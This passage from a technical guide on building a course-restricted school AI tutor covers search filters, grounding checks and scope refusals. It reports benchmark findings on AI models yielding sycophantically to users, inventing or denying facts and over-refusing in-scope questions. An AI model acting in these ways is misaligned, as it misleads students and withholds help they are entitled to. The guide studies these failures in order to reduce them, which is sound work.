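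The user's role determines which content types the application allows, although it doesn't appear in the filter. If the model writes "any" for a student, the application replaces the last condition with a list of the five permitted types. For a teacher, it could add solutions to that list.

Students can't widen the first three conditions through the chat, because the application never reads their values from it. If a student gets the model to search for "teacher's copy of worksheet 4", those words become the query, and the search compares them only with passages that pass the filter. This protection depends on correct tags, correct code and students not getting hold of a teacher's login. A tutor without logins, like RockStartIT's, can still limit searches to a set course, but it has to treat every visitor as a student and can't determine which module each one has reached.

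OpenAI applies the filter before it searches by meaning. If it searched first and removed forbidden passages afterwards, ten results might shrink to one or none, even if suitable passages ranked just below the original ten.

### Letting the model choose or forcing a search

By default, a model may answer without searching. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have settings that change this:

| What the model may do | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
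|---|---|---|---|
| Call a tool or answer directly (default) | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` |
| Must call at least one tool | `required` | `any` | `ANY` |
| Must call a particular tool | the function's name | `tool` | `ANY` with one permitted function |
| May not call a tool | `none` | `none` | `NONE` |

Google also has a preview setting called `VALIDATED`, which leaves the choice to the model but enforces the schema if it makes a call.

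Several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reject requests that force a tool call. Others, such as Opus 5, accept them but skip the reasoning they normally do before a call. For models that reject forced calls, Anthropic recommends the default setting and notes that the prompt still influences which tool the model picks.

A school can still have a search on every turn, with any model, if the application runs the search before contacting the model. The application uses the student's message as the query and sends the results along with the question. Anthropic's *Search results* describes this method and its use alongside a tool that lets the model search again in the same conversation. The second search is useful because messages such as "What about the other one?" make poor queries.

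Forcing a search has drawbacks. If a student types "thanks", the model still has to write a query, the search returns whatever passages are nearest, and the model may start explaining remainders again. At the prices given earlier for GPT-6.2 Sol, the search costs about 1 cent with five passages or 3.5 cents with 20, and it delays the reply. The application can skip the search for a short list of messages such as "thanks" and "ok", though students will write others that aren't on the list. It should force the call only in the first request of each turn, because otherwise the model has to keep searching and can never reply.

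Search results can also make an answer worse. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' answers without web search, with a forced search, and when the models could choose whether to search. In one test, the models described 500 subjects from real chats. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, forced search worsened 32% of the descriptions that were good without it and improved 44% of the rest. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 or 0.86 out of 1 in all three conditions. But a Mistral model never searched when it had the choice, and scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 when forced to search.

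The study treats a search as unnecessary if the model can answer well without it. A school would often want that search anyway, because the model's own answer may be correct but use a method the course hasn't taught. For a restricted tutor, failing to search after a real question is worse than searching needlessly after a student says "thanks".

Schools should also be careful with instructions that discourage searching. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that such prompts suppressed necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. Even the line about greetings and thanks in the definition above could have this effect, so a school should test the tool with and without that line.

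### How often models skip a search they need

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured this with 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The models could choose whether to call a tool, and the system prompt explained when to do so. Of the tasks, 750 required a value from the tool, which Soni set to differ from the value the models were likely to remember. The other 250 needed no tool. The table shows results for five of the models.

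| Model | Skipped a needed call | Called the tool but ignored the result | Made an unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |

Grok-4.3 had the best overall result but still skipped about one in eight needed calls. Today's leading models weren't tested and may do better. But models may skip the search more often on school subjects, because they can already answer questions such as how to check for an even number. A school that lets the model decide whether to search should therefore count how often the model answers course questions without searching.

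A model with several tools can also choose the wrong one. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested 14 models on BFCL v4, a benchmark that counts an answer as correct only if it contains every required call with the right arguments. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 84.5% of tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 81.9%. The failures include wrong tools, missing calls and wrong arguments, and some tasks require several calls at once. `search_course` should be much easier to use because there is no other tool to confuse it with.

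### EduMod-LLM, a course assistant with four search tools

The most relevant test of tool calls in teaching is *EduMod-LLM* (Mittal, Khare and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,000 questions from the discussion forum of Data 100, a data science course with about 1,200 students at the University of California, Berkeley. The assistant had four search functions, for earlier questions and answers, the textbook and notes, the assignments, and course logistics such as deadlines. The team tested the choice of function, the search and the final answer separately to see which part caused a bad answer.

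Two experienced teaching assistants labelled 60 test questions with the functions that suited each one, and a third settled disagreements. The team compared six ways of having a model choose functions against Edison, an earlier system that follows rules written by teaching assistants. The table shows the results with GPT-4o. The F1 score combines the share of chosen functions that were right with the share of right functions that were chosen, and 1 is perfect. Factuality measures how correct the final answers were, from 1 to 5.

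| How the system chose functions | F1 score | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Model could call any number or none | 0.81 | 4.51 |
| Same, with the student's category for the question | 0.81 | 4.54 |
| Model had to call at least one | 0.84 | 4.57 |
| At least one, then more if needed | 0.85 | 4.62 |
| At least one, then another try after feedback from a second model | 0.85 | 4.51 |
| Model chose the function first and wrote the query in a separate step | 0.89 | 4.69 |
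| Edison's fixed rules | 0.90 | 4.54 |

Requiring the model to make at least one call improved its choice slightly, and splitting the choice into two steps helped more. Mittal and colleagues write that flexible selection by a model can outperform rules, but with GPT-4o the rules scored slightly higher. Unlike the two-step method, the rules require each question's category to be known in advance. The factuality scores have margins of error of about 0.12 to 0.16, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

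The search method made a bigger difference. For 111 questions about assignments, the team compared ordinary searches with one that followed the structure of the documents. GPT-4o found where each assignment question began, and the software cut the text there. The system then summarised the pieces in layers, like a table of contents, and a model worked down from the summaries to the right passage. The first result contained 78% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 46% for the best ordinary search. With five results, the figures were 95% and 76%. Searching through the summaries requires extra model calls for each question, but cutting the material at its natural boundaries does not.

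For the final answers, the team gave seven models the same search system and all 1,000 questions. The models' average factuality scores ranged only from 4.50 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 4.65 for GPT-4.1. One of the seven, DeepSeek-V3, scored all the answers, including its own, by comparing each with a teaching assistant's answer. In an earlier check, its scores had exactly matched human scores in over 70% of cases. But it had instructions to be kind and to choose the higher of two scores when in doubt, which may have hidden some differences.

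These results suggest that a school should improve its search before it compares models. They don't show whether the assistant kept to the material. The prompt told the assistant to treat the retrieved text as the primary source, not the only one, and the team didn't measure how many of its claims came from that text. The evidence comes from one large computing course and models that are now old.

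### The provider's file search or the school's own function

A school can use a search tool that the provider runs or write its own function, as in the `search_course` example.

| | Provider's file search | School's own function |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The school sets the filter and the number of results | The school also chooses the arguments, the search method and the message for an empty result |
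| Logging | The provider reports what it chooses to, sometimes only on request | The application can record every query, filter and result |
| Effort | Very little code | Code for the tool call, and a search system if the school runs one |
| Dependence | Works only with that provider's models | Works with another provider's models after small changes |

With OpenAI's file search, the application can still set the filter for each request, so a student can't widen it through the chat. OpenAI includes the search results in its response only if the application requests them. A school should always request them, because it needs the passages to check an answer later.

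The hosted tool also has no `content_type` argument. In the forum post *Multiple File Search tools are unavailable for a single call*, an OpenAI developer forum user describes trying to work around this for a set of game rulebooks by connecting several copies of file search, each with its own filter. The user reports that the copies can't have names or descriptions and that the model kept picking the last one. A school should connect one copy with the student's filter, or write its own function if the model needs to choose among content types.

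For a school with a developer, a good compromise is to write the function but leave the search to OpenAI. The function sends the query and filter to the vector store, which returns up to 50 chunks with their scores. The school gets its own arguments, logs and messages without running a search system. If it later moves the material elsewhere, it only has to change the code inside the function.

Google's closest equivalent to OpenAI's tool is also called File Search. A school can attach its own tags to each file and filter by them. The tool returns these tags with its citations, along with page numbers for documents such as PDFs, so the application can check that each cited passage comes from a permitted module. It can also search images, and Gemini 3 models can use it alongside a school's own functions.

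Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists no hosted file search, so a school that uses Claude has to write the search function itself. The function can return each passage as a "search result" with a source and a title. If the school turns on citations, Claude's reply links its statements to the passages and includes the passages' text.

### What to return when nothing matches

A search by meaning ranks passages by how similar they are to the query, so there is always a nearest one. If a student asks who won the last World Cup, the nearest passage in a Python course might be an exercise about football scores. Without a rule to stop it, the tool will return that exercise as if it were relevant.

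This is risky because models tend to rely on what a search returns. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested four frontier models on questions for which the search results could contain a particular wrong answer. When a model had answered correctly without the tool and then received such results, it switched to the wrong answer in 33% to 40% of cases. These rates are rough because the test had only 90 questions. Also, a weak match in course material is usually irrelevant rather than false. But a restricted tutor is supposed to rely on its search results, so it is more important not to return bad ones.

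The function should therefore return an explicit message when nothing suitable matches:

```json
{"status": "no_approved_material_found", "passages": []}
```

When a search finds nothing, Anthropic recommends returning plain text such as "No results found." instead of an error, so that the model can explain the result and continue the conversation. A technical failure should have a different message, because if the database is down and the tool returns "no approved material found", the tutor will refuse questions that the course covers. The no-results message shouldn't mention passages that the filter removed, since that would reveal to the student that a hidden solution exists.

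To recognise a weak match, the software can use a score threshold. Each result has a score for how well it matches the query, and the software drops results below the threshold. OpenAI's setting runs from 0 to 1, and the company warns that a high value may exclude useful passages. It gives an example that shows the difficulty, with these scores for the question "When did we go to the moon?":

| Passage | Similarity in meaning | Shared words |
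|---|---|---|
| The date of the first lunar landing | 65% | 0% |
| The name of the first man on the moon | 43% | 27% |
| A remark about eating a moon cake | 28% | 40% |

A threshold of 0.3 for similarity in meaning would remove the moon cake and keep the other two. A threshold of 0.5 would also remove the first man on the moon, which doesn't answer this question but might help with a related one. Scores based on shared words would put the moon cake first.

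No single threshold suits every course, because scores depend on the search method and the material. A school can choose a threshold by running 50 questions that the course covers and 50 that it doesn't, and noting the highest score for each. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5, the tutor wrongly gets no results for four covered questions (8%) and gets weak passages for ten outside ones (20%). Lowering the threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. Starting low is usually better, because the model may identify that a weak passage doesn't answer the question, but it can't use a passage it never receives. A second search with different words also helps, since CourseChat's searches often missed existing material.

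A threshold works best on questions that have nothing to do with the course. It won't catch a request for another way to check whether a number is even, because the passage about remainders closely matches that question.

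## Keeping answers within the retrieved passages

Even after a good search, the model's reply can depart from the retrieved passages in three ways:

- The passages lack something, and the model fills the gap from built-in knowledge, for example by adding `n & 1`.
- A passage conflicts with what the model learned, and the model overrides it, for example by writing the usual symbol instead of the course's own.
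- The model misreads a passage. The passage explains that even numbers leave no remainder, and the model writes `n % 2 == 1`.

### When the passages lack the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call passages sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definite answer. Passages on the right subject may still be insufficient. If a student asks when worksheet 4 is due, a passage stating that worksheets are due a week after the lesson helps only if another passage gives the lesson's date.

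*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested how models respond to such gaps, using questions about the video game Minecraft. The team gave 27 models a search tool for the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had answers in that copy, and 300 concerned features that appeared on the wiki later. For those 300, the search returned related pages but never the answer, and the team found no sign that the models had learned it in training. The correct response was to admit not knowing. The table shows how often some of the models did so.

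| Model | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 33.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Average of all set-ups tested | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |

One search helped a lot, but on average the models still failed to flag the gap in more than 40% of cases. Larger and newer models did no better. The test included no Anthropic models and none of OpenAI's largest, so those may behave differently.

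Some models invented an answer, and others denied that the thing existed. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the retrieved pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and so would provide 0 points. With one search, 13.8% of replies to the unanswerable questions were denials of this kind. If module 2 doesn't mention Python's `&` operator, a programming tutor could make the same mistake and tell a student that the operator doesn't exist.

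Further searches made models less likely to say that an answer was missing, and barely improved their answers to the other 700 questions. GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search. After more searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same. The retry in the `search_course` definition makes sense when the first search finds nothing, but it carries some risk because a model that keeps searching will eventually find something that looks close enough.

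In earlier work, Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Part of this drop was an improvement, because they counted all questions, including those that the retrieved passages answered.

School questions add another difficulty because the model can often answer them without the passages. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that most models correctly declined to answer when a passage was incomplete, but often answered anyway when the question was ambiguous and general knowledge could supply an answer.

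### When a passage contradicts the model

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question came with a sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. In one version, the model received only the sentence and the question. In another, it had already answered from memory in the same conversation before receiving the sentence as a new source. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

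| Model | Sentence and question only | After answering from memory | After answering from memory, best-known third of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% |

Most of the models rarely overrode the sentence if they hadn't yet answered. Once they had answered, all but Gemini overrode it much more often, especially on well-known facts, which make up most of a school syllabus. If a tutor answers a student's first question without searching, it may favor that answer over the passage it retrieves on the next turn. This is another reason to force a search on the first question.

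The experiment used single invented sentences, and Jeripity Venkata warns that such results don't transfer reliably to real retrieval systems. A course passage is longer and usually true, which may make it more persuasive.

A model that relies on retrieved passages will also rely on wrong ones. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models (3.8 to 8 billion weights) instructed to decline when the evidence was inadequate. Models that reliably declined when the evidence was missing still answered in up to 74% of cases when a fluent but wrong passage was present. An outdated worksheet in the knowledge base could have the same effect. If the search returns both the old and new versions, the model may detect the conflict. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in every such task in *LIT-RAGBench*, but many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest.

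### When the model misreads a passage

Models also make mistakes when the retrieved passages contain the answer. Joren and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller Gemma model on three sets of questions. When the passages were sufficient, the models usually gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer. Some failed to combine facts from different passages or to do the arithmetic correctly.

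Those models date from 2024, but newer ones still have the problem. In the Minecraft test, the search returned the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions, but the models' average accuracy was 68.5%. Part of the difference comes from strict marking and half marks for partly correct answers, so the share due to misreading is unclear. In one clear misreading, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked which animal would make a cave spider run away. The top passage stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos, but the model replied that the context didn't contain the answer.

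A school can make misreading less likely by keeping related facts in the same passage. If a worksheet's record includes the due date, the model doesn't have to work it out from a rule and a timetable.

### What the instruction to use only the passages achieves

The simplest countermeasure is an instruction in the system prompt, for example:

```text
Answer questions about the subject or the course only from the passages
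that search_course has returned. If a passage differs from what you know,
follow the passage. If the passages don't contain the answer, return only
the code NOT_IN_MATERIAL. Never conclude that something doesn't exist
because the passages don't mention it.
```

This kind of instruction works very well when a document conflicts with the model's own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata repeated 100 of the questions with an instruction to answer "Based ONLY on" the document, and all five models gave the document's answer almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge instead, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models followed the same document in only 6% to 12% of cases. The experiment didn't test whether the "Based ONLY on" instruction also works after a model has answered from memory.

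Results are mixed when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Thakur and colleagues tested nine set-ups of six open models, giving each the top-ranked passage and an instruction to answer only from the context. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. The search probably caused most of these false refusals, because the top-ranked passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions. With five passages, the right one was included for 91%. A school that uses a strict instruction therefore needs a good search to avoid frequent false refusals.

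Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, got much worse results from a similar instruction. They told 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Even Phi-4, which did best, refused 18.3% of the questions it could have answered.

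The difference probably arises because Chen and colleagues used near misses, which are passages that contain nearly everything needed to answer the question. For a question about when the director of *Parasite* was born, a near miss would name the director but leave out the birth year. The instruction seems to work when the gap is obvious and to fail on near misses. Course material produces plenty of near misses because it contains many similar worksheets.

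### Checking citations and quotations with software

The school can also require a citation for every claim about the course. Software can then compare the identifiers cited in a draft, such as `even-hint-1`, with those the search returned. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that rejects any citation that isn't in the retrieved evidence and requires at least one supporting passage for every claim. If a draft fails, the system goes back once to check relevance or declines to answer.

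*Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025) tested a check of this kind on 1,080 answers about program code. The software accepted 92% of the answers and flagged 8%. Manual inspection found real faults in all the flagged answers, such as citing a file that didn't exist. However, an accepted citation shows only that the cited code was in the model's input, not that it supports the claim.

In about a third of the accepted answers, the model hadn't cited anything, and the software had attached the top search result as the source. A school shouldn't copy this feature, because it makes an unsupported claim look supported and students can't tell the difference.

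Exact quotations allow a stricter check. The model returns its answer in parts, each with the words that support it:

```json
{
  "text": "An even number leaves no remainder when you divide it by two.",
  "passage": "even-explanation-1",
  "quote": "even numbers leave no remainder when divided by two"
}
```

The software looks for the quotation in the passage, ignoring spacing and capitalization, and rejects that part of the answer if the words aren't there. It should require a minimum length, perhaps five words, because a quotation such as "the number" would match almost any passage. It's safer to ask the model for the words than for their position in the text, which GPT-4o mini often got wrong in work by Lê and colleagues.

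This check guarantees that the quoted words are in the approved material, but the model's own sentence can still be wrong. If the model wrote "An even number leaves a remainder of 1" above the same quotation, the software would accept it. Displaying the quotation lets the student or teacher notice the mismatch.

The application also has to check each part before showing it, so students can't watch the reply appear word by word as they can with RockStartIT. If a part fails the check, the application can ask the model once for a correction and leave the part out if the correction fails too.

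### Using a second model as a checker

Checking whether a passage supports a claim requires reading both, so it is a task for a language model. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) contains instructions for such a checker. For each claim in the reply, the checker finds the cited source, notes what it states, and labels the claim as correctly cited, incorrectly cited, missing a citation or needing none. A tutor's application could block a reply that contains an incorrectly cited or uncited course claim. Running this check on GPT-6.2 Sol adds about 1 cent per reply, and the student has to wait for the second model.

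The checker has built-in knowledge too. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that models marking answers against a supplied reference can fail by relying on their own knowledge instead. A checker in a Python course might approve `n & 1` because it works, even if the passages don't mention it. It should therefore be instructed to check whether the passages state the claim, not whether the claim is correct, and a school should test it with true statements that the course doesn't contain.

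A second model can also check whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question before the tutor writes anything. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label passages as sufficient or insufficient, and it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 cases. Chen and colleagues built a harder test from pairs of similar passage sets, only one of which was sufficient. Their own checker, which combines three small components, scored the sufficient set higher in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for a leading model asked directly and 50% for guessing. The checker takes 36.5 milliseconds per question, but the school would need its own machine with a graphics processor to run it.

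Joren and colleagues advise against declining whenever a checker finds the passages insufficient, because models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They instead combined the checker's label with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. This is sensible advice for a general assistant, but many of the correct answers given without sufficient passages come from the model's built-in knowledge, which the school wants to keep out of a restricted tutor. Declining whenever the passages are insufficient suits such a tutor better, if the search is good enough to keep false refusals rare.

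### Sending a fixed reply when evidence is missing

When the search returns `no_approved_material_found`, even after a retry, the application can send a fixed reply without asking the model to write one:

> I can't find this in the material for your course. Please ask your teacher, or try describing it in other words.

This is the only point where software fully prevents gap-filling, because the model writes nothing. The application should use it only for questions about the course, not for messages such as "thanks". Questions that the tutor should refuse before any search need separate rules.

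A search can return passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer, and the model has to recognise when this happens. *RefusalBench* (2025) prompts each model either to answer or to return a specific refusal code. A tutor can use the same method with the code `NOT_IN_MATERIAL`, which the application replaces with the fixed reply. The model still decides when to refuse, but it doesn't write the refusal, so it can't add a guess or claim that something doesn't exist.

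### When a student doubts a correct answer

A tutor may give a faithful answer and then abandon it when the student objects, because models tend to agree with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. For example, it may correctly explain that `7 % 2` gives 1, then accept the student's claim that the remainder must be 5 because a calculator shows 3.5.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that every one gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Newer models were no worse than older ones. The experiment measured only first replies, before any user had pushed back.

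*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations. A simulated user sent eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, five messages each and adapted the pressure to their replies. The 500 scenarios covered everyday subjects such as work, health and relationships. A system prompt that put accuracy first made all eight models yield less, but it also made their replies colder. That matters for a tutor because a pupil who gets a cold correction may stop asking questions.

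*Bridging LMS and Generative AI* (Mzwri and Turcsányi-Szabo, 2025) describes Ask ME, an assistant for a first-year programming course at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest. Ask ME copies the relevant course page from Canvas, the university's learning platform, into the model's input. The system prompt instructs the model to check an answer against the course content when a student doubts it, and to change the answer only if new information supports the change.

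The paper shows one conversation in which the model keeps its answer with this instruction, and one in which it abandons its answer without the instruction. These examples don't show how often the instruction works. In a two-month pilot, 120 students sent 14,746 queries and rated the replies at more than 4.6 out of 5 on average. The ratings don't show this either, because a student might give 5 out of 5 to a reply that wrongly agreed with them. Ask ME is also less restricted than the tutor described here, since it answers from built-in knowledge when a question falls outside the course content.

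Pulipaka and colleagues count it as a failure if a model changes its answer just because the user insists, but also if it ignores good new evidence. For a restricted tutor, new evidence would normally mean an approved passage. If a student objects, the application can force another search so that the model can check its answer against the passages instead of relying on the student's confidence. This also helps when the model keeps repeating a wrong answer it gave from memory.

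For the student with the calculator, a good reply would say that 3.5 is correct for ordinary division, quote the passage on remainders and ask how many are left over when seven sweets are put into pairs. If the student has found a real mistake in a worksheet, the tutor shouldn't correct the course by itself. It can tell the student that the worksheet may be wrong, and the application can send the conversation to the teacher.

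### What the tutor may add from general knowledge

A rule to use only the passages would make a tutor useless if taken literally. The tutor needs ordinary language to understand the question, arithmetic to work through an example, and some knowledge of the world to invent a new one. In the thread *AI Tutor not grounded only in course content?*, a user on the forum of Articulate, which sells software for making online courses, gives the example of a marketing course. If a learner asks whether Coca-Cola fits a model from the course and the tutor replies "What's Coca-Cola?", people will soon stop using it.

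ShawnAbsolam, who started the discussion, accepts that some general knowledge is necessary. The worry is that learners can't tell which parts of a reply come from approved content and which come from the model's training. This is the stronger point, and it suggests that the school should write down what the tutor may add and how it must label it. A policy for the Python course might look like this:

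| Kind of statement | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Course claim: a method, definition, notation, date or requirement | `%` gives the remainder | Needs a citation and an exact quotation from a retrieved passage |
| Invented illustration: new numbers, names or situations | Shirt number 14 | Allowed if the tutor labels it as its own and uses only methods from the cited passages |
| Outside fact: a statement about the world that the passages don't contain | How football teams number their shirts | Left out, unless the student raised the subject and needs the fact to apply a course idea; then labelled as not from the course |

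Under the exception in the last row, the tutor may mention that Coca-Cola sells soft drinks, mark this as general knowledge, and then apply the model as the course defines it. For safety, a school chemistry course could remove the exception.

Suppose a student asks how to check whether a number is even, wants to use this to sort football shirts, and adds a question about whether defenders always wear even numbers. A reply that follows the policy could be:

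> According to the course, "even numbers leave no remainder when divided by two" (Worksheet 4, explanation). To find a remainder, you can use "the modulo operator `%`, which gives the remainder of a division" (Worksheet 4, hint). Here's an example I made up. For shirt 14, `14 % 2` gives 0. What does `7 % 2` give, and what can you conclude about shirt 7? The course material doesn't cover how teams choose shirt numbers, so I can't answer that part.

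The software can confirm both quotations, but not that the model has put each sentence in the right category. A model could avoid the citation rule by presenting `n & 1` as part of an invented example. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes a system for developing research ideas that similarly requires each important claim to either trace to a retrieved record or be marked as untraced. Software checks enforce parts of this policy, for example by stopping a run when a citation is invented.

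For a programming course, a school can add a check on the code itself. The application keeps a list of the operators and functions taught up to each module, and a small program scans the code in every reply for anything else. In module 2, it would find the `&` in `n & 1` and block the reply, whatever label the model had given the example. It would also block a harmless reply that repeats a student's own `&` to explain an error, so the list needs an exception for code the student has already written. A history or literature course has no such list, so the school has to rely on the second model and on teachers reading samples of the replies.

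## Refusing questions outside the course

To decline a question outside the course, a tutor needs the model or the software around it to identify the question as outside. The system prompt, a separate classifier and the search can each help with this, but each also leads the tutor to refuse some questions that the course covers.

### Four kinds of question

| Kind | Example from a student in module 2 | Good reply |
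|---|---|---|
| Covered | How do I check whether a number is even? | An answer from the passages, with a citation |
| Beyond the syllabus | Can I do it with binary digits instead? | One sentence explaining that the course material doesn't include this, then the nearest method it does include |
| Unrelated | Who won the last World Cup? | A short, friendly refusal and an offer to help with the course |
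| Mixed | How do I check for even numbers, and who won the last World Cup? | A full answer to the course part and one sentence declining the rest |

Questions beyond the syllabus are the hardest to handle because searching for them returns passages that look relevant. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea et al., 2024) gives the example of a flight-booking bot that has just confirmed a trip to Miami. A request for a good book is clearly off topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like a natural next step, even though the bot's only job is to book flights.

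An AI research assistant for drug discovery had similar trouble. According to *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), it gave clear, seemingly relevant replies to ten requests outside its scope, but seldom recognised that it wasn't built for the type of molecule in question. Ten requests is a very small sample, but a chemist could easily make such a request in good faith.

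What counts as outside the course also changes during the term. If module 9 teaches `&`, the binary question is out of scope for a student in module 2 but in scope for one in module 9. The application can give the model a list of module titles so that the tutor can tell the student in module 2 that the topic comes later. Unlike solutions, these titles usually don't need to be hidden from students.

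The table compares the three mechanisms in the order in which a school would normally add them.

| Mechanism | What it receives | What it produces | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope rule in the system prompt | The rule, the conversation and the question | The reply itself, which may be a refusal | Answers outside questions, more often as the conversation gets longer |
| Classifier before the main model | The question, the previous turn and a list of course topics | A label that the application acts on | Stops oddly worded course questions and rejects mixed questions whole |
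| Refusal after an empty search | The query and the scores of the passages | A fixed reply | Lets questions beyond the syllabus through, and refuses covered ones after a poor query |

### How well a scope rule works

A scope rule is very easy to add, and researchers have tested it more than the other mechanisms. Sreedhar and colleagues gave models a role, such as helping bank customers, and a standard sentence for declining anything else. GPT-4 Turbo declined 74% of the off-topic messages written by a language model, but only 52.5% of the 100 or so written by two experts, which were closer in meaning to the conversation so far. Nearly all the models also became easier to distract as conversations got longer.

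Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 narrow roles, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and asked 50 suitable questions for each role. They also asked 3,351 exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and law, first plainly and then disguised as requests that belonged to the role. The table shows the English results for some of the models.

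| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Plain outside questions refused | Disguised outside questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
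| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The largest hosted models did well on plain questions from outside the course. Of the cheaper models, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered almost everything, while GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the questions it should have accepted. A school that switches to a cheaper model could therefore get either problem, and a test made up only of outside questions would not detect wrongful refusals.

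These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably do at least as well on plain questions, though that is a guess. The larger gap in the evidence is that the test contains few questions like the one about binary digits, which fits the subject but falls outside the syllabus. Most of the test questions, plain or disguised, are unrelated to the assistant's subject, such as an anatomy question put to a bank assistant.

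Answering one disguised outside request can also make a model much less likely to refuse later ones. Lei and colleagues tested this with a tutor-like assistant for personnel matters. After such a mistake, Llama 3.3 refused 53% of plain outside questions, down from 99.6%, and 2.8% of disguised ones, down from 68.9%. Mistral still refused 99% of plain questions, but only 29.2% of disguised ones, down from 92.9%. Qwen-3 30B held up better, refusing 80.6% of plain questions and 69.5% of disguised ones. These were all open models, so the figures don't show whether refusal rates for GPT-5 or Claude would fall as far. A school can limit this drop by starting a new conversation for each exercise. Nitze also suggests limiting the number of requests per user, since a tutor that can be persuaded to do other work runs up costs for the school.

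The wording of the rule also affects what the model refuses. The role descriptions in *OffTopicEval* had eight parts, including the permitted and forbidden tasks, a standard refusal and sample replies. Llama 3.3 refused 18% of plain outside questions with only the opening part, 85% with six parts and 71% with all eight. Mistral accepted fewer suitable questions with the longer prompt, down from 91% to 72%. Adding rules to keep a tutor on topic may therefore also make it refuse questions it should answer.

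Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after every user message to go back to the system prompt before replying. This raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate for disguised requests from 4% to 85% and barely affected suitable questions. GPT-5's rate rose from 63% to 73%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began refusing more than 40% of suitable questions. An application can add the reminder automatically, so it is worth trying, but only alongside a test that the model still answers questions the course covers.

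A tool definition can unintentionally limit which questions a model will answer. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave models questions they could answer unaided, along with a tool for a related task. In every subject the best model answered all 50 questions, but some models answered few or none. The effect was strongest when the tool's task was closest to the question, such as a tool for definite integrals and a question about an indefinite one. This suggests that some models treat the limits of the tool as limits on what they may answer. Adding an instruction about the tool's scope raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer rate from 65.6% to 93.4%. Some of this reluctance is useful in a restricted tutor, but it can also stop the model from doing a simple sum that a covered question requires.

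### A classifier before the main model

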